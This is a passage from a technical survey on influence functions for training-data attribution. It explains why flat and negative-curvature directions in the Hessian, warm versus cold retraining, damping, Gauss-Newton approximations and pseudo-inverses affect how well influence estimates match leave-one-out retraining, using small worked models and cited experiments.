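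Even if a minimiser exists, training may stop before reaching it. Developers often stop early to limit overfitting, and the gradient at the final weights is then not zero. In the two-weight model without weight decay, if u = v and training stops at uv = 0.9, the Hessian's eigenvalues are 1.7 and 0.1. If it stops at uv = 1.1 instead, they are 2.3 and −0.1. The direction that was flat on the curve now has slight curvature, whose sign depends on the side from which training approached.

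Kühn and Rosenow explain this by splitting the Hessian into two parts. The first, the Gauss-Newton matrix, comes from the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's outputs. The second comes from the curvature of the outputs with respect to the weights, multiplied by the slope of the loss. A symmetry of the network gives the Gauss-Newton matrix a zero eigenvalue at any weights, but guarantees a zero eigenvalue for the full Hessian only at stationary points.

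### Measured Hessians

Early measurements on small networks showed that the Hessian has a few large eigenvalues, about as many as there are classes, well separated from a continuous bulk. Papyan (2019), in *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians*, traced the large eigenvalues to the way the logits' gradients cluster by class. Most of the remaining eigenvalues in trained networks lie close to zero.

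Kühn and Rosenow looked for the origin of this bulk in a ReLU network with 410,880 weights, trained to sort CIFAR-10 images into ten classes. They removed the ReLUs, kept the trained weights, and worked out which directions would be flat in the resulting linear network. From this they predicted about 900 directions of high curvature. Apart from nine outliers, the 900 leading eigenvectors of the real Hessian had almost no overlap with the predicted flat directions, while lower-ranked eigenvectors lay almost entirely within them. They had rescaled the images to sharpen this boundary, which was more gradual with the original images.

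A surplus of weights over conditions cannot explain this result. The standard CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images, and with ten outputs for each image it would impose 500,000 conditions, more than the network has weights. Yet over 99% of the directions in the network's weight space were nearly flat. Kühn and Rosenow attribute most of these flat directions to weakly broken symmetries and the rest to directions in which the images hardly vary.

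Researchers disagree about the cause. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, derives the same pattern from a nearby, highly symmetric configuration whose invariances are not explained by the symmetries of the weights. The cause matters for attribution because only a true symmetry of the network guarantees that moving in a flat direction leaves predictions unchanged.

Negative eigenvalues are harder to reconcile with the classical derivation, since the Hessian has none at a minimiser. Cooper cites earlier measurements in which they were few and small. But in a residual network (a common type of image classifier), Schioppa and colleagues found a smallest eigenvalue of about −5, with regularisation of the order of 10⁻⁴. The regularisation would have to be about 50,000 times stronger to cancel that curvature. An eigenvalue of −5 is also hard to dismiss as a flat direction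 measured slightly off the curve, unlike the −0.1 in the two-weight model.

### Language models

A large language model may have fewer weights than training examples. If a model with 8 billion weights trains on a trillion tokens (the words and word fragments it learns to predict), even one condition per token would give 125 times as many conditions as weights. Text also contains the same conflict as the two-weight model, because identical passages continue in different ways, so no weights can bring the loss to zero. Cooper's theorem covers only zero-loss solutions, so it gives no surface of solutions here, but the minimiser still need not be unique.

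The symmetries remain in language models, whose attention heads carry information between positions in a text. In the standard design, each head multiplies its inputs by a value matrix, takes a weighted average over positions, and multiplies the result by an output matrix. No nonlinearity acts between the two matrices, so any invertible matrix and its inverse can be inserted between them without changing the head's output, as in a linear network. For a head of size 128, that gives 128² = 16,384 flat directions at a minimiser. If both matrices have full rank, weight decay with the same strength for all weights still leaves the 8,128 directions that correspond to rotations. The output layer has another symmetry, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

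The loss may also have no finite minimiser. If a token in the vocabulary never occurs in the training text, lowering its logit always reduces the loss a little, and a model with an adjustable bias for each token can keep lowering it indefinitely. Weight decay on the biases would prevent this. Even then, training usually ends when the compute or data budget runs out, whether or not the gradient has reached zero.

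Direct measurements at this scale are recent and rough. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, used short passages from Wikipedia to estimate the Hessian spectrum of OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion weights. They found extremely large negative eigenvalues and concluded that the model had not memorised the text. *HessFormer* (2025) reports large negative outliers in a model with 70 billion weights and calls them strange for a trained model.

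Neither result shows that training stopped away from a minimiser. Influence functions use the Hessian of the training loss, and weights that minimise that loss need not minimise the loss on other text. Granziol and Juarev describe their plot as "only indicative" because they do not know the details of OpenAI's training procedure or data. They also lacked the resources to repeat the measurement with datasets of different sizes.

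Fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller dataset for a particular task, allows a closer test because the data are known. It can also give the model more weights than it needs to fit the data again. With three classes, even a million examples impose only three million conditions, while the models often have hundreds of millions of weights. *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape* (2024) tracked the Hessian while fine-tuning two language models on a three-class task and a third on summarisation. Earlier studies of smaller networks had seen negative eigenvalues gradually disappear during training, but the size of the largest negative eigenvalue relative to the largest positive one followed no consistent pattern across these three models. Training may therefore not end at a minimiser even when a network has many times the weights it needs to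 fit the data.

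## Which solution retraining reaches

After an example is removed, the training loss on the remaining data may have many minimisers. Which one retraining reaches depends on the starting weights and on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps. Researchers use either cold-start retraining, which begins from the original initial weights as if the example had never been in the dataset, or warm-start retraining, which continues from the weights trained on the full dataset. Warm-start retraining takes much less computation because most of the training is already done. Both methods reach the same minimiser when the loss is strongly convex, but in an over-parameterised model, removing the example can appear to have an effect under one method and none under the other.

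### How gradient descent picks a minimiser

For linear least squares, the minimiser that retraining reaches can be worked out exactly. The model's output is the dot product x·θ, and the loss on an example with target y is ½(x·θ − y)². The gradient of that loss is (x·θ − y)x, the error multiplied by the input, so every step of gradient descent moves the weights by some combination of the training inputs. The weights never move in a direction at right angles to all of the inputs. These directions are the flat ones, because moving along them leaves every training prediction unchanged.

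The minimisers of a least-squares loss differ only by displacements in flat directions. Gradient descent never moves in these directions, so with small enough steps it converges to the one minimiser it can reach without doing so. By Pythagoras' theorem, this is also the minimiser nearest to the start, because reaching any other would add a displacement at right angles to the first. Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022) state the same result for quadratic losses in general in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization*. When training starts at zero, the nearest minimiser is the one with the smallest weight norm. The "implicit bias" in the paper's title is this kind of preference, which comes from the training procedure, not the loss.

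Different optimisers can reach different minimisers from the same starting point. Suppose the only training example has input (2, 1) and target 5, so that every pair of weights with 2θ₁ + θ₂ = 5 fits it perfectly. Starting from zero, gradient descent ends at weights (2, 1). Adam, also starting from zero, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. The first weight's gradient is always twice the second's, and the division cancels this factor of two, so both weights take equal steps and end at about (1.67, 1.67). On a new input of (1, 0), the first model outputs 2 and the second about 1.67. Vicol and colleagues cite work that identifies the measure of distance that other optimisers minimise, and in 2022 they described the extension to neural networks as an active area of research.

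### Three weights and two examples

Suppose a linear model with three weights is trained with squared loss on two examples. The first has input (1, 0, 0) and target 1, and the second has input (1, 1, 0) and target 0. Fitting the first requires θ₁ = 1, and fitting the second requires θ₁ + θ₂ = 0, so the minimisers are the points (1, −1, t) for any number t. Both inputs have zero as their third entry, so gradient descent from zero never changes the third weight and converges to (1, −1, 0).

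Removing the second example leaves θ₁ = 1 as the only condition, so the line of minimisers becomes a plane. Cold-start retraining moves only the first weight and ends at (1, 0, 0). Warm-start retraining begins at (1, −1, 0), which already fits the remaining example, so the gradient is zero and the weights do not change. On the test input (0, 1, 0), the model's output is θ₂, so the original and warm-started models both give −1, while the cold-started model gives 0.

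The influence estimate for the second example is zero because the model fits that example exactly, which makes its gradient zero. The Hessian is singular, but the choice of substitute for its inverse doesn't matter, since any matrix times a zero gradient is zero. The estimate is correct for a warm start but captures none of the effect under a cold start. The estimate for the first example is also zero, although cold-start retraining without that example stays at (0, 0, 0).

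When a model fits all its data exactly under squared loss, every influence estimate and every warm-start effect is zero. The estimates and effects would therefore agree perfectly, but comparing them would not show which examples shaped the model.

As with the straight line whose slope depended on a single point, the solution stays the same as long as the example has any weight, so even a cold start ends at (1, −1, 0). The cold-start solution jumps to (1, 0, 0) only when the weight reaches zero, and no derivative taken at full weight can reflect that jump.

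(This assumes that training runs until it converges, which takes longer the smaller the weight. If the second example has a weight of 0.001 instead of its original ½, then 10,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.1 bring θ₂ only to about −0.63. For a run of fixed length, the jump becomes a steep slope.)

### What a warm start retains

After the warm start, the weights still satisfy θ₁ + θ₂ = 0, a condition imposed by the removed example. Vicol and colleagues studied this kind of dependence on earlier training in nested optimisation, where an outer problem adjusts some quantity, such as the training data or penalty strength, and an inner problem trains a model for each setting. They list influence estimation as one example. They note that most algorithms for such problems come with an analysis that assumes a unique inner solution, although people often run them on neural networks that have many.

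In a simple geometric picture, the inner solutions for each outer setting form a line in weight space. A cold start always moves the weights to the point on the current line nearest the origin, while a warm start moves them to the point nearest where they last stopped. If the outer problem cycles through settings whose lines share a point, the warm-started weights converge to that point. They then fit all the settings at once, even though the loss at any moment includes only one.

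Vicol and colleagues used dataset distillation to test how much a warm start can retain. This technique replaces a large dataset with a few synthetic examples chosen so that a model trained on them does well on the original data. The model was a linear classifier, and the original data were 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. The outer problem's variables were one synthetic image and ten numbers giving its mixture of class labels.

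| Accuracy on the original digits | One synthetic image | Ten synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Cold start | 30.7% | 89.1% |
| Warm start | 90.8% | 97.5% |
| Retrained from scratch on the warm start's final images | 12.9% | 17.1% |

Guessing among ten digits would score about 10%, so the final synthetic image contained almost nothing that a fresh model could use. The warm-started classifier reached 90.8% because it had trained on earlier versions of the image. The label mixture kept shifting between classes during the run, which in effect trained the classifier on all ten digits in turn.

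This matters for leave-one-out tests because they also compare a model before and after a change in its data. A warm start measures how far the remaining examples move the weights from where the removed example helped put them. In a flat direction, they don't move the weights at all. Finding out what a model would be like if it had never been trained on a document requires a cold start, which usually takes too much compute.

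### Why a small penalty does not cure this

In linear regression, weight decay (called a ridge penalty) makes the minimiser unique, so cold and warm starts reach the same solution if both run to convergence. But the penalty does not make the influence estimate reliable.

Add (γ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss of the three-weight model, and let w be the weight on the second example, which is ½ in the full dataset and 0 after removal. Setting the gradient to zero gives θ₃ = 0 and

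θ₂ = −θ₁ · w/(w + γ),

with θ₁ close to 1 when γ is small. The fraction is close to 1 if w is much larger than γ, and it is 0 if w is 0. The table gives the exact values of θ₂, which is also the prediction at (0, 1, 0).

| Weight w on the second example | γ = 0.01 | γ = 0.0001 | γ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (full) | −0.943 | −0.999 | −1.000 |
| 0.01 | −0.485 | −0.990 | −1.000 |
| 0.0001 | −0.010 | −0.500 | −0.990 |
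| 0 (removed) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The solution now changes smoothly with w, but nearly all the change happens where w is about as small as γ, and that region shrinks with the penalty. As the penalty approaches zero, the solution approaches (1, −1, 0) for every positive w and (1, 0, 0) at w = 0, which is the same jump as before.

With γ = 0.0001, the second example has a small error and therefore a small gradient. The influence function predicts that removing it raises θ₂ by 0.0002, but the true rise is 0.9994, about 5,000 times as much. This happens even though the derivation's three requirements are met: the minimiser is unique, the Hessian is invertible, and retraining to convergence ends on the right branch. These requirements guarantee that the derivative exists and describes the right model, but not that it accurately predicts the effect of removing an example entirely.

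The reason is that the second example has a leverage of 0.9998, calculated with the penalty included. Cook's exact formula divides the influence estimate by one minus the leverage, which here is only 0.0002. Leverage this high is normal in over-parameterised linear models. If no training input is a linear combination of the others, every example's leverage approaches 1 as the penalty goes to zero.

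The penalty also makes warm-start retraining slow. Once the second example is removed, only the penalty acts on θ₂, and the curvature in that direction is just γ. With γ = 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.1, 7,500 steps from a warm start move θ₂ from −0.999 to about −0.93. Stopping there would give a measured effect of 0.07, while the converged value is 0.9994. A cold start avoids this problem in this example because θ₂ starts at zero and stays there.

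### The first tests on neural networks

Koh and Liang ran the first well-known test of influence functions on a neural network in 2017, and they used a warm start. They trained a convolutional network with 2,616 weights on a tenth of the MNIST training images. It had not converged after 500,000 steps with Adam, since another 500,000 lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. The Hessian was not positive definite, so they added 0.01 to its diagonal. For one misclassified test image, they removed each of the 100 training images with the largest estimated influence in turn, and each time retrained from the trained weights for 30,000 steps. The Pearson correlation between predicted and actual changes in test loss was 0.86.

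They explained why incomplete training need not spoil such a comparison. At unconverged weights the gradient g of the training loss is not zero, so further training would move the weights even with no example removed. After an example is removed, one Newton step, a jump to the stationary point of the local quadratic approximation, moves the weights to first order by −H⁻¹g + (1/N)H⁻¹∇ℓ. The first term is the same whichever example is missing, so it adds the same constant to every result and leaves the correlation unchanged.

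The result was encouraging, but the network was not over-parameterised in the sense of having more weights than conditions. More than 5,000 images with ten outputs each imposed over 50,000 conditions, about twenty times the number of weights. The test therefore did not show what happens in larger networks.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021) studied that question in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. They began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers from three species with four measurements each, because it can be modelled with a network small enough for its Hessian to be inverted exactly. They trained on the full dataset for 60,000 steps of gradient descent, then retrained from those weights for 7,500 steps, leaving out one example each time. Their main measure was Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the examples in two lists.

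In a network with one hidden layer of five units, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.508 without it. Without weight decay, the Hessian was singular, so Basu and colleagues had to add 0.001 to its diagonal, and the estimated weight changes were much further from those that retraining produced. Widening the hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers lowered it too. These results are what one would expect if flat directions were the problem, but Basu and colleagues attributed part of the decline with depth to growth in the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, which they thought made the linear approximation worse.

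The next experiments used larger image classifiers, with 40 influential training images per test image and warm-start retraining for 6% of the original number of steps. The Spearman correlations below are for the test image with the highest loss, and the networks are ordered roughly from small and shallow to large and deep.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
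|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The pattern from Iris held on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, three of the five networks gave better estimates without weight decay, so a missing penalty cannot be the only cause of inaccuracy. Basu and colleagues suggest that the estimates were better on CIFAR-10 because networks of similar depth are less over-parameterised there, but they say the precise reasons for the variation are hard to establish. The correlation also varied with the test image, from 0.38 to 0.92 for the small convolutional network with weight decay.

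They also tried ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, with a network of about 25 million weights. Both correlations were below 0.15 for each of two test images. It is doubtful that this tested influence functions at all. When they trained the original model for two more passes over the complete data, the loss on one of the two test images fell by 0.679. Retraining without an image also took two passes, so a change of that size could easily hide the effect of removing one image among 1.2 million.

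Basu and colleagues checked their warm-start shortcut against retraining from scratch. They reported that the two methods produced close weights and similar correlations with the influence estimates. The closeness of the weights is the more convincing finding, because two sets of retraining results can correlate equally well with the influence estimates and still disagree with each other. But the check used networks small enough to retrain repeatedly from scratch, so it is weak evidence about larger ones, and the three-weight model shows that the two methods need not agree.

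### A dispute about the yardstick

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, replied that the tests might be at fault. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no statistically significant effect of depth or width on the correlation. They suspected that the earlier trend reflected a lack of repetition, since Basu and colleagues had reported no statistical tests. They agreed, however, that regularised models gave better estimates.

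The repetition is an improvement, but the two experiments are not quite the same. Epifano and colleagues retrained only the last layer and computed influence only for its weights. In their experiments on depth, every hidden layer had five units, so the last layer had 15 connections to the three outputs at every depth. Training the last layer with the earlier layers fixed is also a convex problem. Their result is therefore weak evidence on whether extra flat directions in the rest of a deep network harm the estimates.

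They raised two objections to the method of validation. The first was that Spearman correlation ignores the sizes of the effects. They showed two sets of results that both scored about 0.85, although the predicted losses followed the real ones in one set and deviated widely from them in the other. The second was that nobody had shown that a warm start is equivalent to retraining from scratch for large datasets. During retraining, the test loss settled smoothly on Iris but made sharp jumps on MNIST, which they interpreted as the model leaving the minimum it had reached. The jumps suggest this, but large steps within a single valley could also cause them.

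On larger networks, the correlations Epifano and colleagues measured fell sharply as the number of weights grew, much as Basu and colleagues had found. Epifano and colleagues concluded that the flawed validation procedures provide no evidence that influence functions are inaccurate. By the same reasoning, the procedures provide no evidence that influence functions are accurate. Epifano and colleagues acknowledged that they could not say exactly where or why the validation breaks down. By then, Bae and colleagues had started to separate the sources of the mismatch, including the choice of starting point, as a later section explains.

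### Retraining a language model without a phenomenon

A more recent evaluation uses a cold start and removes groups of examples rather than single ones. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2-type language models from scratch on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. For each of several properties, such as a grammatical construction or a fact about the world, they trained one model on all the text and another on the text without the sentences that carry the property. Both models started from the same initial weights.

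The grammar tests used pairs of sentences such as "There are few cars" and "There are all cars", of which only the first is grammatical. Sindlinger and colleagues kept the pairs that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, because the removed sentences had made a difference for those pairs. They then ranked training sentences by how much more each influenced the correct sentence than the incorrect one, and counted how many of the top ten had the property.

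For the models trained on the most text, the share varied by property. It reached 86% for the construction with "there", at most 51% for two other constructions, and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". A keyword search found the reflexives every time. For facts, the best method reached 35% on one body of text and 26% on another. K-FAC, which approximates the curvature layer by layer, was the strongest method for grammar. The weakest method overall ignored curvature.

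Many of the other sentences in the top ten lacked the property but were related to it, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for a question about "himself". Whether it is a mistake to rank such a sentence highly depends on what the ranking is for. The sentence may well have helped the model learn the construction, and if so, an accurate influence estimate should rank it highly.

The experiments with facts show that removing relevant text can have little effect on a model's answers. Removing the sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, along with many that mentioned only one, lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points on the facts that the text supported. In the model trained on Wikipedia, only 261 facts went from right to wrong. Some answers improved, because removing the sentences about Warsaw also removed a wrong answer to questions about other capitals.

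Sindlinger and colleagues did not compare the predicted size of a change with the actual size, so their results do not establish how accurately influence functions estimate leave-one-out retraining. They also scaled every gradient to the same length before scoring, which discards the information that an exactly fitted example has a gradient of zero. Each pair of models started from the same weights but saw the data in different orders, and they trained each model only once, so some of the differences between a full and a filtered model may come from the order of the data rather than the missing sentences.

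## Damping, pseudo-inverses and linearised networks

The starting weights and optimiser determine which minimiser retraining reaches, but the formula H⁻¹∇ℓ includes neither. To get a single answer from one trained network, researchers have to choose among the minimisers in some other way. Some damp H or invert only part of it. Others replace the network with a linear model whose loss has a unique minimiser.

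### Damping as a penalty on distance

Damping adds a positive constant λ to every diagonal entry of H, so the response becomes (H + λI)⁻¹∇ℓ, where I is the identity matrix. This raises every eigenvalue by λ and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged. The gradient's component along an eigenvector with curvature h is therefore divided by h + λ instead of h. Once λ exceeds the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue, every h + λ is positive and H + λI is invertible.

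In the earlier model, the curvatures are 2 and 0.01, and the gradient is 1 along each weight. Damping with λ = 0.01 reduces the response from 0.5 to 0.498 along the first weight and from 100 to 50 along the second. Damping therefore changes the response mostly along weights that the data constrain weakly.

The same answer comes from leaving the matrix alone and changing the loss to

J(θ) − εℓ(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ*‖².

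The new term penalises distance from the trained weights θ*. Its gradient at θ* is zero, so θ* is still a stationary point when ε = 0. Its Hessian is λI, so the Hessian of the full objective is H + λI. The five-step derivation then gives (H + λI)⁻¹∇ℓ as the exact derivative of the response. A preference for staying near the trained weights, with strength set by λ, therefore replaces the uniqueness assumption here.

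Damping is a different penalty from L2 regularisation (weight decay), although Koh and Liang described damping as corresponding to it. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero and is part of the training loss, so θ* already reflects it. Investigators add damping only after training, and it pulls the weights towards θ*. Leave-one-out retraining doesn't include damping, and Bae and colleagues call the resulting difference between the penalised and unpenalised warm-start solutions the proximity gap.

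The damping penalty can be read more naturally as early stopping, because stopping gradient descent early on a quadratic loss has much the same effect as penalising squared distance from the starting weights. Suppose training resumes from θ* on the perturbed loss for T steps with learning rate η. In a flat direction, the weights move by ηT times the perturbation's gradient, whereas damping with strength λ moves them by 1/λ times that gradient. The two agree if λ = 1/(ηT), so with a learning rate of 0.1, λ = 0.01 corresponds to about 1,000 steps.

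Negative eigenvalues make λ hard to choose. The residual network that Schioppa and colleagues examined in 2023 had an eigenvalue of about −5, so λ would have to exceed 5 to make every eigenvalue positive. The damped response along a direction with curvature 1 would then be less than a sixth of the undamped one. A smaller λ may still leave the matrix invertible, but the formula then follows a stationary point of the penalised loss that isn't a minimiser. Damping can also make an invertible matrix singular. In the two-weight model f = uv, stopping training at uv = 1.1 with u = v gave eigenvalues of 2.3 and −0.1, so adding λ = 0.1 makes the second eigenvalue zero.

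### Replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix

Most recent work avoids negative eigenvalues by damping the Gauss-Newton matrix G instead of H. For training example i, let Aᵢ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to the weights, and let Lᵢ be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. Then G is the average of AᵢᵀLᵢAᵢ over the examples. G leaves out the part of H that comes from the curvature of the outputs as functions of the weights.

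If the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are, Lᵢ has no negative eigenvalues. For any direction v, the curvature vᵀGv is an average of terms (Aᵢv)ᵀLᵢ(Aᵢv), none of which can be negative. So G has no negative eigenvalues at any weights, and any λ above zero makes G + λI invertible. In the two-weight model with u = v, the eigenvalues at uv = 0.9 are 1.7 and 0.1 for H, and 1.8 and 0 for G. At uv = 1.1, H has a negative eigenvalue, while the eigenvalues of G are 2.2 and 0.

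G can differ from H even at a unique minimiser. Suppose a model with one weight θ outputs θ on one example and θ² on another, with targets 3 and 0. If the training loss is the mean of half the squared errors, it is strongly convex and its minimiser is θ = 1. The Hessian there is 3.5 and G is 2.5, so a response computed with G is 40% too large. The two matrices agree when the model fits every example exactly, because the part of H that G omits is proportional to the errors.

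G is as large as H, so big models need a further approximation. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC to estimate influence in language models with up to 52 billion weights. They found it about as accurate as the older iterative methods and much faster. They applied it only to the multilayer-perceptron layers, which process each position in a text separately.

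### Inverting only part of the matrix

The pseudo-inverse H⁺ does not require a choice of λ. It divides the gradient's component along each eigenvector by the curvature h where h is non-zero, and sets the response to zero along flat directions, where h is zero. If the equation HΘ′ = ∇ℓ has any solution, it has many, which differ only by displacements in flat directions. The pseudo-inverse resolves this non-uniqueness by selecting the smallest change in the weights, H⁺∇ℓ. Adding any flat displacement would make it longer, because the two are at right angles.

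*Gauss-Newton Drifting Extends Natural Gradient Descent* (Dumont, Lacombe and Vialard, 2026) deals with the same choice in training generative models. Its matrix G is singular because some changes to the weights leave the model unchanged. The paper gives the pseudo-inverse and damping as two ways of picking an update. Optimisation researchers know the damped update as the Levenberg–Marquardt method.

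The two methods can give completely different responses along a flat direction. The table shows the response along four eigenvectors when the gradient's component along each is 1. The last column shows the response when we keep only the eigenvector with the largest curvature.

| Curvature h | Damped, λ = 0.01 | Pseudo-inverse | Largest curvature only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.498 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
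| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.005 | 200 | −200 | 0 |

As λ goes to zero, the damped inverse's entries for directions with non-zero curvature approach those of the pseudo-inverse, but its entries for flat directions, where the curvature is zero, equal 1/λ and grow without limit. So the damped answer converges to H⁺∇ℓ if ∇ℓ has no component in any flat direction, and diverges otherwise.

The circular trough from the earlier example shows both cases. At the minimiser (0, 1), the curvature is 0 along the trough and 2 across it. The example with loss ½(θ₁² + θ₂²) has gradient (0, 1) there, so downweighting it gives a damped response of (0, 1/(2 + λ)), which approaches (0, ½) as λ goes to 0. The pseudo-inverse gives the same vector, and its length, ½, is the rate at which the trough widens.

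With ℓ = θ₁, the gradient is (1, 0) and lies along the trough. The damped response is (1/λ, 0). At ε = 0.001, this predicts a shift of 0.1 if λ = 0.01, which is nearly right for the penalised loss. If λ = 0.0001, it predicts a shift of 10, although the trough has a radius of 1. The pseudo-inverse gives (0, 0) and so predicts no movement, but the minimiser of the unpenalised loss moves a quarter of the way round the circle. The pseudo-inverse's output doesn't show that its condition has failed, so an investigator would have to check the condition separately.

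This check is unnecessary for the Gauss-Newton matrix G. Under squared error, a direction is flat for G only if moving along it changes no training output to first order. Each training example's loss is then also unchanged to first order, so no training gradient has a component in that direction. The same is true for cross-entropy. The condition can fail for the full Hessian, because the curvature of the loss and the curvature of the outputs may cancel along a direction that changes the outputs.

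### Keeping the leading eigenvectors

The table's jump from 100 to 0 is a practical problem because a computed Hessian rarely has eigenvalues of exactly zero. The pseudo-inverse divides by an eigenvalue of 0.000001 whether it reflects a small but real curvature or a flat direction measured with error.

Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, keep only the eigenvectors of H whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value. They find these with the Arnoldi method, which starts from a random vector and multiplies it by H repeatedly, about 200 times in their experiments. The products span a small subspace that approximately contains the leading eigenvectors. They use H's action on this subspace to estimate those eigenvectors, project every gradient onto them, and divide by the eigenvalues. They can store the eigenvectors and reuse them for every training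 example, which made the method practical for image models with 300 million weights.

The method keeps the eigenvectors with large curvature. These have small eigenvalues in H⁻¹, so, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out, they contribute least to the inverse. Keeping the eigenvectors with small curvature instead gave worse results. Part of Schioppa and colleagues' explanation is that if the estimate of H contains random errors of similar size in every direction, the variance of the response along an eigenvector is proportional to 1/h². For example, an error of up to 0.0005 either way could make the computed response anywhere from 667 to 2,000 instead of 1,000 when the true curvature is 0.001, but would change it by less than 0.03% when the curvature is 2.

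Noise makes the estimates in low-curvature directions unreliable, but the true response is often largest there. Dropping those directions makes the overall estimate more stable but may leave out the largest part of the effect. Schioppa and colleagues also argue that errors in these directions matter less because they barely raise the quadratic approximation to the training loss, but a measurement on a test example may depend on those same directions.

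Schioppa and colleagues (2023) give the restriction a cleaner interpretation. They freeze the weights along the flat directions at their trained values and apply the implicit function theorem to the remaining directions, where the Hessian is invertible. The solution is then locally unique, but only because the flat directions are frozen. If the discarded eigenvalues are exactly zero, this is equivalent to using the pseudo-inverse. In practice, the Arnoldi method also discards many small but nonzero eigenvalues.

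The 2021 experiments tested how well influence finds mislabelled training examples, on the assumption that such examples have an unusually large influence on their own loss. On a network of about 3,000 weights, small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, keeping enough of its leading eigenvectors worked better than using the whole matrix. Schioppa and colleagues attributed this to near-zero eigenvalues in the exact Hessian.

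They also compared the method with random projections of the gradients, which ignore curvature. With ten projections on a translation model, its average precision was 47.8 out of 100, against 31.3 for random projections. With 100 projections on an image classifier with 800,000 weights, random projections did slightly better, at 93.9 against 92.9. A fine-tuned vision model ended at a saddle point, so they kept only the Hessian's positive eigenvalues, and the gap between the two methods was again small. These tests show that the restricted inverse can be useful for cleaning data, but none compared predictions with retraining, so they don't show whether freezing the dropped directions gives the right response.

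### Responses in the two-weight model

The two-weight model f = uv shows what a choice among solutions does and does not affect. Its examples have targets 2 and 0, its minimisers form the curve uv = 1, and its flat direction is (u, −v). At a minimiser, the gradient of the target-0 example is (v, u), and H is this vector multiplied by its own transpose. The gradient has no flat component, so the pseudo-inverse gives a genuine solution:

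H⁺∇ℓ = (v, u)/(u² + v²).

The response is (0.5, 0.5) at (1, 1) and (0.118, 0.471) at (2, ½). The change in the product uv is v times the change in u plus u times the change in v, which is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 at (1, 1) and 0.059 + 0.941 = 1 at (2, ½). The predicted rate of change in the model's output is therefore the same at both points, although the predicted change in u is more than four times as large at (1, 1).

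The prediction for uv is also right to first order. Downweighting the target-0 example by ε changes the best output to 1/(1 − ε), which has slope 1 at ε = 0.

The pseudo-inverse gives one of many solutions. Adding any multiple c of the flat direction gives another, so at (1, 1) the response could equally be (0.5 + c, 0.5 − c). All of these solutions give the same prediction for uv, but the prediction for u could be any number. In general, the influence on a measurement m is well defined if ∇m has no component in the flat directions, even when the influence on the weights is not. Measurements of the model's outputs meet this condition along exact symmetries, but a measurement of a single weight usually doesn't.

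The pseudo-inverse's value for u describes retraining by gradient descent with very small steps, starting from the trained weights. This descent begins by moving along (v, u) and not along the flat direction, so its first-order change in u matches the pseudo-inverse's prediction. A different optimiser could reach the same output with a different u.

Damping reduces this agreement. The damped response is (v, u)/(u² + v² + λ), so the predicted rate of change in uv is (u² + v²)/(u² + v² + λ). With λ = 1, this is 0.67 at (1, 1) and 0.81 at (2, ½). The function and the data are the same at both points, but the influence estimates for the output now differ. With λ = 0.01, the rates are 0.995 and 0.998, so the discrepancy is negligible when λ is small compared with the non-zero eigenvalues.

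### What counts as a small move

The length of a move depends on the units of the weights. In the two-weight model, replace u with 10a, so that the output is 10av. The point (u, v) = (1, 1) becomes (a, v) = (0.1, 1), and the model is otherwise the same. The gradient of the target-0 example is now (10, 1), and the pseudo-inverse gives a response of (10, 1)/101. In the original units, u changes by 0.990 and v by 0.010, whereas each changed by 0.5 before. Most of the change now falls on u because a change in u is only a tenth as long when measured in a.

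The predicted change in uv is still 1, so for this model the new units affect only the weights. They can also affect predictions when a direction is flat because of limited data rather than a symmetry of the network. Suppose a linear model has two weights and two training examples that share the input (2, 1) but have targets 4 and 6. Any weights with 2θ₁ + θ₂ = 5 minimise the loss. Downweighting the first example gives a pseudo-inverse response of (0.4, 0.2), so the prediction on a new input of (1, 0) rises at a rate of 0.4. If we write θ₁ as a/2, the pseudo-inverse response in the new coordinates changes θ₁ by 0.25 and θ₂ by 0.5, so the rate becomes 0.25. The prediction on the training input rises at a rate of 1 in both cases.

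Damped predictions depend on the parameters' units even where pseudo-inverse predictions don't. With λ = 1 at (u, v) = (1, 1), the predicted rate of change in uv is 0.67 in the coordinates (u, v) and 101/102, or 0.99, in the coordinates (a, v).

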